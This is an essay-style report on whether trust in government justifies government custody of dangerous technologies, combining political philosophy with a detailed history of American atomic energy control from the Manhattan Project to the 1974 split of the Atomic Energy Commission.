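# Can trust in government justify giving it control of dangerous technologies?

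## The argument and what it has to show

The "who else" argument works by elimination. Somebody is going to control a dangerous technology, every other candidate looks worse than a government, and so a government should control it. People have reasoned this way about the atomic bomb, stocks of smallpox virus, encryption keys and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a version of the argument to defend a government-run AI project. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, used another when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic quarrelled over military uses of AI. The argument has no single author, and most people who use it leave some of its steps unstated.

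In this report, the holder of a technology is whoever has practical control of it, whether or not they own it. Custody means possessing the technology and operating it. Oversight means the power to inspect a holder, set limits on it or stop it, without being the holder. For example, an army has custody of the warheads in its bunkers, while a regulator that can shut down a private nuclear power station has oversight of it. A check is any person or body that can detect or block misuse without the holder's consent. The "who else" argument is for custody, but many of the reasons people give for it support oversight instead.

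### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The technology exists, or will exist whatever any one party decides.
2. Someone must hold it.
3. The candidates are individuals, companies, governments and international bodies.
4. Of these, a government is the least bad.

Therefore a government should hold it.

The opening premise rules out going without the technology. It is a forecast, usually made by someone who has in mind a rival who would build it anyway. The claim that someone must hold the technology is ambiguous, because "someone" can mean one holder or several who have to agree. Listing the candidates then narrows the field, and ranking them selects one.

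The argument's strength comes mostly from comparing governments with the alternatives. Its proponents already grant that governments are bad, so listing the crimes of governments does not refute it. A critic has to show either that some other arrangement is better or that being the best option is not enough to justify government control.

The ranking also doesn't specify which governments it applies to. Americans who accept the conclusion for their own government rarely want Russians to be right in accepting it for theirs. If governments are preferable because they have elections and independent courts, the conclusion applies only to governments that have them, and only while they do.

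### The case from knowledge and the case from accountability

Two kinds of reason support ranking governments above the other candidates. One is epistemic. A government knows more about the danger, or can find out more, than anyone else. It has spies and intercepted messages, so it may learn of a foreign weapons programme years before a company does. It employs specialists in subjects that have no civilian market. It can also compel disclosure, by subpoena, by inspection or as a condition of a licence, where a private party can only ask. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He preferred a king to a parliament partly because a king can consult experts of any rank, well before he has to act and "with as much secrecy as he will", while an assembly is too large to keep a secret.

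This argument has two difficulties. Outsiders cannot test a claim that rests on secret information, so they have to take the government's word when they wanted a reason to trust it. Also, the power to compel disclosure is a power over somebody else, so it gives a government good reason to oversee a laboratory, but the government needs a further reason to run the laboratory itself. It may have one if, for instance, the technology can do damage faster than an inspector can react, or if only the builder's staff understand the technology and they will not explain it.

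The political case is that governments are more accountable than others who might control the technology, or have a better right to decide. Voters can remove a government and courts can order it to stop, whereas only shareholders elect a company's board. The case also relies on the state's existing monopoly of force. It holds that one more weapon changes little for a state that already has the army and the police, while the same weapon in private hands would create a second armed power. This is a fair point about another tank, but a much weaker one about a technology that would let the army's commanders do without soldiers, or the government do without voters.

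The two cases are also in tension. Elections and courts restrain a holder only if voters and judges can find out what it has done, but secrecy is one of the government's advantages in the epistemic case. A proponent who relies on both must explain who, outside the chain of command, sees the secret material and has the power to act on it.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

People often state the conclusion in terms of "trust", which can refer to either trust or trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude that one party has towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party. A trustworthy party must at least be competent and willing to do what it is trusted to do. The epistemic case mostly concerns competence, and the political case mostly concerns willingness. The encyclopedia also treats trust as normally a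 three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, so a good record at one task does not carry over to another. A health ministry that runs an honest vaccination campaign has shown little about how it would guard a stock of live virus.

The "who else" argument works only if governments are trustworthy, and evidence that people trust them does not show that they are. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust; a 2007 British poll that she cites found that 90% generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. She argues that finding out who deserves trust is far harder, because untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. People therefore need indirect evidence, which audit and other forms of accountability are meant to provide. In O'Neill's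 account, these work by punishing bad performance and by giving non-experts something to judge from. She also recognises their limits. Britain added accountability for two or three decades while reported trust fell, and badly designed targets can make an institution worse at its job. Secret programmes face a further problem, because an audit that the public may not read gives the public nothing to judge from, however well it disciplines the staff.

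According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they are trusting that person. Mark Warren applies this to politics in his introduction to *Democracy and Trust* (1999). He writes that liberal democracy grew out of distrust of traditional authorities, and that more democracy has meant more oversight of authorities and less trust in them. If he is right, it is in keeping with the liberal democratic tradition to ask who will oversee the government before trusting it with a dangerous technology.

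Philosophers disagree about whether trustworthiness depends on motives. Some think a trustworthy party must act from goodwill, while others think it is enough that its interests align with those of the people relying on it. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) quotes Warren as saying that in politics nobody can take such an alignment for granted, though the article disputes the approach to trust behind the remark. The motives of a government that holds dangerous weapons matter when circumstances change. For example, a government that behaves well only because judges are watching will stop once it no longer has to obey them.

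### Hobbes, Locke and Madison

The classic dispute over how much power to give a ruler has the same structure, and its participants saw most of the difficulties. In *Leviathan*, written during the English civil wars and their aftermath, Hobbes argued that people live in a condition of war unless a common power frightens them into keeping their promises, and that the only way out is to give all their power and strength to one man or one assembly. He granted the obvious objection that this leaves subjects exposed to the passions of whoever has the unlimited power. People may imagine many evil consequences of such power, he wrote, but the consequences of lacking it are "much worse". This is the fourth premise, with a sovereign in place of a government and the war of all against all in place of the other candidates.

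Hobbes is more than a crude ancestor of the argument because he tried to prove that his list of options was complete. He argued that a sovereign cannot be limited, since anyone able to impose limits would have more power and would therefore be the real sovereign, which only moves the problem. He also argued that the sovereign's powers are useless if divided, because courts cannot enforce judgments without soldiers, and soldiers are no use without the power to raise money. England had divided these powers between King, Lords and Commons, and Hobbes thought the belief in dividing them had caused the civil war. He also saw that physical control can override legal arrangements, writing that command of the militia by itself "maketh him that hath it sovereign".

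He also argued that subjects could expect decent treatment because a king's riches and security come from their strength, so his private interest coincides with the public interest. This incentive lasts only while the king depends on his subjects. A ruler with some other source of wealth and defence would have less reason to care how they fared.

John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* appeared in 1689. The University of Maryland's *A Political Treatise for the Ages* presents them as a refutation of the absolutism of Charles II and James II and of the theories that supported it. It names Robert Filmer, who defended the divine right of kings, as Locke's opponent rather than Hobbes, but the second treatise also directly opposes Hobbes's position. Locke held that people leave the state of nature when they acquire a common judge to whom any of them can appeal. An absolute prince makes the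 laws and carries them out, and nobody can hear a complaint against him, so he remains in the state of nature towards his subjects. They are worse off than before, since they have lost the liberty to judge and defend their own rights. Locke wrote that accepting this for the sake of safety supposes people so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

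The comparison to lions is about how much harm each party can do. Private wrongdoers are numerous and each does limited damage. A ruler with an army may be less likely to attack, but he can do far more harm when he does. Ranking the candidates only by how often each misbehaves leaves out this difference in harm.

Locke also had a theory of how people get into this position. Early societies, he thought, often handed power to one good man without setting conditions, because they knew him, feared outsiders more than one another, and needed a general. This worked for a time, but "successors of another stamp" inherited the powers without the virtues. People then learned to give lawmaking to collective bodies and to place different parts of government in different hands. Custody of a technology also outlasts the officials who first receive it, so anyone who argues from the character of the present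 government has to account for the governments that follow.

In *Do we want trust in government?* (1999), Russell Hardin separates two ideas that are confused in this debate. The first, which he associates with Hobbes, is that government lets citizens trust one another. Almost everybody except anarchists accepts this. The second, which he associates with Locke, is that citizens might trust the government itself. Someone can accept the first idea and reject the second, so a person may want the state to stop private groups from making plague but still not want it to keep plague itself.

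A century after Locke, James Madison, defending a constitution, wrote in *Federalist 51* (1788) that the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". He considered elections the primary control, but wrote that experience had also shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". The main one was to give the officials of each branch the legal means and personal motives to resist the others. This answers Hobbes's regress, because several powers of roughly comparable strength can limit one another without a greater power above them. Each of Madison's branches had a veto, a vote or a court, and none was sovereign in Hobbes's sense.

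Although the United States eventually had a civil war, as Hobbes would have predicted, governments with divided powers have lasted for long periods without one. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that sovereignty cannot be divided at all. Divided control is therefore an option, and the open question is what its disadvantages are.

Madison wrote that for the separation of powers to work, the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. If judges or the executive depended on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". He added that each branch's defence against the others must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". By that standard, checks that were strong enough for an eighteenth-century executive may be too weak for one that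 has just acquired a new weapon, even though the checks themselves have not changed.

### Comparing real institutions

People who object to government custody are often told that they are comparing governments with an ideal. The economist Harold Demsetz gave this complaint its standard form in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He contrasted a "nirvana approach", which judges an existing institution a failure because it falls short of an ideal one, with a comparative institution approach, which chooses between "alternative real institutional arrangements". He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private enterprise would invest too little in invention and that government or some other body outside the profit system should therefore finance it.

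The nirvana approach is prone to three fallacies, according to Demsetz, and each has a counterpart here. One is assuming that an alternative is better without examining it. Another is the free lunch, where a critic treats a missing safeguard as a defect without asking what would have to be given up to provide it. The last is supposing that people could be different. Arrow had counted risk aversion as a weakness of private enterprise, and Demsetz answered that government employees are risk-averse too, and that politicians are also averse to political risks. An argument that contrasts greedy executives with public-spirited officials makes the same mistake, since the two groups are much the same kind of people.

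Demsetz's principal charge against Arrow was that he had examined one institution and drawn a conclusion about another. Nobody can learn whether government would do better, Demsetz wrote, by studying private enterprise alone. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens this to a skating judge who watches only the first contestant and then gives the prize to the second. That describes many uses of the "who else" argument fairly well, even though the argument compares real candidates and so seems at first to have Demsetz's support. The proponent lists the failings of companies at length (a profit motive, lax security, an unelected chief executive) and then favours government control without examining the government's record with comparable technologies. The other side can make the same mistake by listing government abuses and then favouring private control.

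Demsetz had trouble following his own advice. Daniel Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that two years earlier, in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz had claimed to compare several institutions but analysed only one. Demsetz does allow an ideal as a yardstick, provided that the analyst measures every practical alternative against it, in the longer passage reproduced in *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) on the blog Conversable Economist. An analyst may therefore ask how far government custody falls short of perfectly safe custody, so long as they ask the same of company custody and every other arrangement that could actually be set up.

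### What the argument leaves open

Even if an honest comparison ranks government above individuals, companies and international bodies, it does not follow that government should control dangerous technologies. The first reason is that the list may leave out the right answer. *Is the Best Good Enough?* (Peter Lipton, 1993) examines a similar problem in the philosophy of science, which Bas van Fraassen had raised against inferring that a theory is true because it is the best explanation available. Scientists can rank only the theories they have thought of, and the truth may lie among the others. Lipton compares believing the top-ranked theory to betting on a runner for Olympic gold only because nobody in Britain runs a faster mile.

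Lipton did not accept this as an argument against science, because a scientist can compare a theory with its own negation, and one of the two must be true. This reply does not transfer well to choosing who should hold a technology. Either the government holds it or it doesn't, but the danger of the second option depends on who holds it instead and under what rules. Kevin Davey (2024) offers more help in *There Are No Bad Lots*, where he argues that the inference is sound only for someone who already has justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, so it comes fairly late in an inquiry. By the same standard, a person who asks "who else?" should already have looked for other possible holders.

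Two kinds of option tend to be missing from the argument. One is divided control, where a company operates the technology but a regulator can stop it, two bodies must both consent before anyone uses it, or several states run it together. The other is not building the technology, or destroying it if it already exists. The opening premise, that the technology will exist, is supposed to rule out this second kind, but it can be true just because governments believe it, if each builds the technology because it expects the others to. Whether an agreement could prevent this depends on whether the parties could verify each other's compliance, which varies by technology.

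Second, the least bad option may still not be good enough. Lipton gives the example of a drug with serious side-effects. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it has to know how likely it is to cure the patient, not just that it is more likely to do so than any other drug. Hobbes didn't need to show that a sovereign was good enough, because he thought the alternative was perpetual war, and almost anything is better than that. But the alternative to holding a dangerous technology is sometimes not having it, which would be a real loss for a source of cheap electricity but might be a small one for a stock of a virus that no longer circulates.

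The remaining problem is that controlling the technology can change the government that holds it. The ranking describes the candidates before the handover, when a government still needs its courts, its taxpayers and its soldiers' obedience. If the technology reduces any of those needs, the top-ranked government becomes harder to restrain once it has control, and its past good conduct is weaker evidence than it seemed. The extreme result is a concentration of power, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer resist or reverse. *Trust and interests* (2007), a Crooked Timber blog post by a scholar of trust, argues that powerful people mostly have little interest in behaving trustworthily towards weaker ones unless somebody outside can punish them. Some will behave well regardless, but the author would not count on it.

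A company would also change if it came to hold a decisive weapon, so this argument does not support private custody. It applies more strongly to governments, though, because they already control the police and the army. Oversight carries a milder form of the risk, since a regulator gains leverage over the firms it regulates and may abuse that leverage, but does not acquire the weapon.

### A worked example

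The comparison becomes clearer with numbers in it. Define the expected harm of an arrangement as the chance of each way it can fail, multiplied by the damage if it does, summed over all the ways:

H = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here p is a probability over some fixed period and d is damage in arbitrary units. All the figures below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

For example, a company might have a 3% chance of misusing the technology, which would do 100 units of damage, and a 4% chance of letting someone steal it, which would do 50. Its expected harm is 3 + 2 = 5. For a government, the chance of each might be only 1%. Theft would still do 50 units of damage, but misuse would do 400 because the government also has an army. Its expected harm is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, slightly less than the company's.

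If the government's chance of misuse is 1.5% instead of 1%, its expected harm rises to 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, which is more than the company's. The government is still only half as likely as the company to misuse the technology, so it is still true that governments are more responsible than companies, but the conclusion that the government should have control is now false. The two expected harms are equal when the government's chance of misuse is 1.125%, and nobody can estimate that chance to within an eighth of a percentage point. If the third gap is real, custody itself will also raise the chance after the handover.

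Another option, missing from the original list, is to require both the company and the government to consent to any use. We can set the damage from misuse involving both at 500, because no one with access would be left to object. The chance of theft rises to 5%, because a thief can now try two organisations. To allow for Hobbes's objection to divided power, we can also add a 1% chance of deadlock, with a damage of 100, in which the technology is urgently needed and the parties cannot agree.

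The total now depends on how the two decisions are related. If they are independent, the chance that both want misuse is 3% of 1%, or 0.03%, which contributes 0.15. Theft contributes 2.5 and deadlock 1, so the total is 3.65, the lowest so far. But if the company gives in 80% of the times the government wants misuse, the chance of joint misuse is 0.8%, which contributes 4. The total is then 7.5, the highest so far, and that counts only misuse that the government starts.

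| Arrangement | Misuse | Theft | Deadlock | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 3% × 100 = 3 | 4% × 50 = 2 | none | 5 |
| Government alone, 1% misuse | 1% × 400 = 4 | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | none | 4.5 |
| Government alone, 1.5% misuse | 1.5% × 400 = 6 | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | none | 6.5 |
| Both must consent, independent | 0.03% × 500 = 0.15 | 5% × 50 = 2.5 | 1% × 100 = 1 | 3.65 |
| Both must consent, company gives in 80% of the time | 0.8% × 500 = 4 | 5% × 50 = 2.5 | 1% × 100 = 1 | 7.5 |

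The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 400 as exactly as bad as a 4% chance of losing 100, but many people would consider the first risk worse, particularly if the larger loss took away the means of correcting later mistakes. The formula also leaves out benefits, so a total of 3.65 could still be too high for a technology that does little good.

On these figures, with the government's chance of misuse at 1%, shared control beats government custody only if the company gives in less than 20% of the time. Above 30%, shared control is worse than leaving the company alone with the technology. Shared control is therefore worth very little if the company is in no position to refuse. A company that depends on government contracts, needs a government licence, or expects a takeover if it resists is in the position of Madison's judge whose salary depends on the legislature.

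## Atomic energy under a government monopoly

The American government already had custody of the atomic bomb when the public first heard of it. The Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its plants, payroll and workforce were comparable in size to those of the American car industry, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project. Few outsiders knew of the project until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Congress then had to decide which part of the government should keep the technology, and on what terms.

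### Soldiers or civilians

The first bill came from the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists that advised the War Department on atomic policy. Its draft of July 1945 proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and powers much like those of the wartime project. Andrew May and Edwin Johnson sponsored the version that reached Congress in October, known as the May-Johnson bill, and Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant defended the commission's sweeping powers before the House. They testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. This is the "who else" argument, but they made it without comparing the government with other candidates.

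Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories revolted. They had tolerated military control of research during the war but would not accept it in peacetime, and they objected especially to the penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's rules to force a showdown, because they thought nationalising atomic research would be a fatal error. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the project's most senior physicists, found the bill acceptable, though with some misgivings. The quarrel was over who would run research and how much scientists could publish, not over whether bombs should be in private hands.

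Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew. On 20 December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill that replaced the part-time board with five full-time civilians. Groves opposed it, partly because it took the weapons out of military custody. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

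The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission a nearly complete monopoly on atomic energy. All plutonium and enriched uranium in the country became the Commission's property, and previous owners received compensation. Only the Commission could legally own plants that made these materials, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Nobody could make or acquire an atomic weapon without its authorisation. It could lend material to hospitals and laboratories, but never enough for a bomb.

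Congress also put checks on the Commission. The Senate had to confirm its members, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The armed services had a liaison committee that could appeal against the Commission's decisions, ultimately to the president. A joint congressional committee oversaw the Commission's work.

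The Act's secrecy rules were harsher than those in the bill the scientists had fought. It restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material or using it for power, until the Commission released it. Anyone who disclosed this data to help a foreign country could get twenty years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if they intended to injure the United States and a jury recommended the sentence. The FBI had to investigate everyone who wanted access. Congress had replaced the soldiers with civilians, but very few voters could see what those civilians did.

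### Why nobody proposed a company

Neither bill proposed private ownership of the bomb. Executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide met the Interim Committee on 1 June 1945 as contractors, and helped convince it that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production plants. The government had paid for the factories and was the weapon's only lawful customer, while electricity from reactors was still years away. A private owner would have taken on enormous liabilities with no market in which to recover its costs. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, had accepted a fee of one dollar and wanted to leave when the war ended.

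Companies still did much of the work. The Act let the Commission hire contractors to run its plants if they reported to it, submitted to frequent inspection and did not subcontract without permission. General Electric took over running Hanford from DuPont in 1946, but the government kept the plant and its plutonium. Government custody therefore meant that the government owned the plants and could replace the private staff who ran them.

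Critics who liken today's AI companies to private makers of atomic bombs are comparing them with something nobody proposed in 1945. A "Manhattan Project" for AI would also have to absorb an existing industry, which the original did not have to do.

### International ownership

Officials seriously considered giving control of atomic energy to an international body. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, set up a board of five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Three of the five were business executives, from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. The board recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and operate every plant that could produce material for a bomb.

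*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) argued that the authority should run reactors itself rather than inspect those run by nations. It warned that under inspection alone, inspectors would have to prove that someone meant to divert plutonium to weapons, and the prohibition itself would encourage evasion. If only the authority could lawfully run a reactor, anyone else who started to build one would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. The consultants compared opening an unauthorised mine to a "red light". They also thought that a body that only inspected would soon know too little to recognise new dangers, and would fail to attract good scientists.

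This epistemic case for custody is better than most later versions because it explains why the power to demand information is not enough. It also counts against national governments, because the consultants held that rivalry between nations made the work so dangerous. On their reasoning, the American monopoly was part of the problem. They admitted that the plan would speed up the loss of that monopoly, though *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the loss inevitable.

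Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, but Baruch wanted punishment for violations to be certain, with no right for the great powers to veto it in the Security Council. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and working out enforcement afterwards. The United States intended to give up its bombs only in stages, as international control took effect.

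Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, and neither moved in six months of talks. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American position by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, in *1946*; the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* gives the date as 31 December), but the vote had no practical effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

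A more tactful plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, recounts that he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He let his foreign minister add international inspection to the Soviet proposals in November 1946, after Americans criticised them for containing none. But Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole.

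The proposed international body was therefore never created, and no one learned how well it would have guarded the material. It needed the consent of the governments it would have replaced, and they refused. Its absence is weak evidence that governments are the best holders, since they helped to cause it.

### Sixty years of locks

The governments that control nuclear weapons deserve credit for a very large achievement. Nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and no private group is known to have built one.

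Government control of material is probably much of the reason no private group has built a bomb. Enriching uranium or breeding plutonium takes large plants, and a group without either material cannot build a bomb, even if it understands the published physics. Control became looser once private firms began to process the government's uranium. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for about 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and investigators never settled whether someone had stolen it or the plant had lost it in processing. Government control also did little to keep the bomb's design secret. Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the wartime project passed information to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

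The absence of nuclear war is harder to credit to government custody, because fear of retaliation, a growing taboo against using nuclear weapons, and luck could also explain it. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence on the way down. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the government's Sandia laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The absence of nuclear war also dates only from August 1945, after the United States, then the only government with the bomb, had used it twice.

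The engineering and procedures that stop a weapon from going off without orders deserve the clearest credit. A permissive action link is a coded lock inside the weapon that interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Later models also disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. A thief, or an officer acting without orders, who lacks the code cannot use the weapon to produce a nuclear explosion.

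The locks came about partly because of congressional oversight. In late 1960 members of Congress's joint committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. They pressed for better safeguards, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe. The committee members were outside the chain of command, but they had access to secret facts and the standing to act on them. The case for government control depends on having people in that position, though those who make it rarely specify this.

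Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. That counts as one vote, and a prompt launch ordinarily takes votes from two separate centres, so a disloyal officer would need accomplices in both.

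Such rules depend on the custodian's willingness to follow them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros until 1977 because they worried about delays. The Air Force denies ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the missiles' custodian disabled its own safeguard for years without its civilian superiors noticing.

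### The president's order

Locks and paired keys restrain everyone who carries out an order to use American nuclear weapons, but the president alone can give that order. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, states that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

This arrangement began as a restraint on generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman held back a third atomic attack, and from then on the Army needed his express authority to drop another bomb. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that Congress rejected the May-Johnson bill for giving the military too much power. But the law that replaced it did not say whether anyone else had to agree before a weapon was used. It let the president order the Atomic Energy Commission to give weapons to the armed services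 for whatever use he thought national defence required. Over the 1950s Truman and Eisenhower used that power to transfer most of the stockpile to the military, which largely ended civilian custody of finished weapons.

To order a nuclear strike, the president contacts the Pentagon's command centre, usually with the help of a military aide who carries the war plans, and proves his identity with a code from a card. He may consult advisers first but doesn't have to. Officers at the centre check that the order really comes from him, then send the crews a coded message, which the crews check again. Land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes. Nobody in this chain has the job of deciding whether the order is sane, only whether it is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for Minuteman duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president,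 and the Air Force discharged him.

Some people regard officers' duty to refuse an illegal order as the missing check on the president. General Robert Kehler, a former head of American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that the military would not follow such an order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. An officer would have a few minutes to decide whether his commander-in-chief's order was illegal, probably without the intelligence behind it, and the president could replace him with someone more willing to carry it out.

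Supporters of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons argue mainly that the decision must be fast. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to arrive, and after detection and assessment a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If a second official had to agree, an enemy might hope to kill or delay that official, which would weaken deterrence. This argument is reasonable for retaliation, but it does not justify sole authority over a first strike, when the president can choose the moment and has time to seek agreement. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2016 to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary certify an order as valid and the attorney general certify it as legal.

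The president can fire both officials in the Betts and Waxman plan. Madison saw the same weakness in judges who depend on the legislature for their pay. Requiring the officials' consent would still slow down an impulsive president, but it would do less to restrain a determined one who had chosen them for loyalty.

### Experiments and fallout

The Commission did its clearest harm to Americans through radiation. President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994, and it reported on 3 October 1995. According to the published edition of its report, *The Human Radiation Experiments* (1996), the federal government sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used very low doses of radioactive tracers, so the total overstates the injury, but a few were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project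 and then the Commission injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it, and hardly any of the patients knew what they were receiving.

The committee found that officials had kept some of this secret because they feared embarrassment and lawsuits, not to protect national security. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Commission instructed staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public had probably done more damage than the radiation itself.

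Congress's joint committee had access to the Commission's secrets throughout, but it was also the Commission's patron and wanted atomic energy to succeed. A House subcommittee published an account of many of the experiments in 1986, but it drew little response. In November 1993, nearly half a century after the plutonium injections, Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of the patients by name, and Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, began to open the files.

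Fallout reached far more people. The government exploded about a hundred bombs above ground in Nevada, beginning in January 1951. After the first of these tests, the snow that fell on Rochester, New York, some 2,000 miles away, was radioactive enough to worry Eastman Kodak, because radiation fogs photographic film. The company complained, and the Commission agreed to tell film makers in advance when tests would happen and where the fallout was likely to go. It gave the public no such warning, and told people living near the test site that they were in no danger.

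One of the products was iodine-131, which settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in drinkers' thyroid glands. Half of it decays every eight days, so a family that had known when to expect fallout could have switched to powdered milk for a few weeks. Congress requested a study of the doses in 1983, and the National Cancer Institute published it in 1997. The study estimated an average thyroid dose of about two rads across the American population of the 1950s. Young children probably received three to seven times the average for their county, because they drink more milk and have smaller thyroids. In August 1997 the institute estimated that the exposure would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 extra thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed. A fuller calculation that year by Charles Land, one of its statisticians, gave a central estimate of 49,000, with a range from 11,300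 to 212,000. These estimates come from dose models, nobody can identify which patients' cancers were caused by fallout, and most people survive thyroid cancer. Even the lowest estimate means thousands of illnesses, some of which a warning would have prevented.

The victims had trouble finding a court that could help them. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah ruled for ten of twenty-four representative claimants, finding that the government had negligently failed to warn people near the test site and to monitor their exposure. An appeals court reversed him in 1987 because the law bars suits over the government's discretionary policy decisions, which included planning the tests. A private company that dropped the same material on the same towns could not have used that defence. Locke objected that nobody could hear a case against an absolute prince, and these claimants were in nearly the same position.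 Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990.

The Cold War does not excuse the Commission for keeping the danger from the people who drank the milk, even if its defenders are right that some testing was necessary and that anyone in control of the technology would have had to test.

### Promoter and regulator

The Commission's civilian work suffered from a conflict of interest that Congress wrote into law. In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on technical data, let private companies build reactors, and gave the Commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, calls these jobs in many respects "inseparable and incompatible", especially within a single agency. Walker was the official historian of the regulator that succeeded the Commission, so he had some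 reason to criticize the old arrangement, but the example he gives is persuasive.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, at Lagoona Beach, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run there without danger to the public. The application was the first under the Commission's new programme to get companies to build reactors, and some members of Congress were complaining that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. The Commission granted the construction permit, reasoning that the builders could answer the open questions before they applied for an operating licence. This was a defensible way to handle a new technology, but it meant the utilities would have spent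 a great deal of money before anyone had to decide whether to refuse the licence. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Willard Libby, an Atomic Energy Commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill a great benefit to mankind. Officials who believe that, and whose agency's success depends on reactors being built, will tend to settle doubtful cases in favour of building, even if they are not corrupt. An agency in that position is a poor check even when it employs good experts and listens to them.

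Critics in the 1960s attacked the Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by 1974 supporters of nuclear power agreed with its opponents that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Commission's two successors began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the research and the weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

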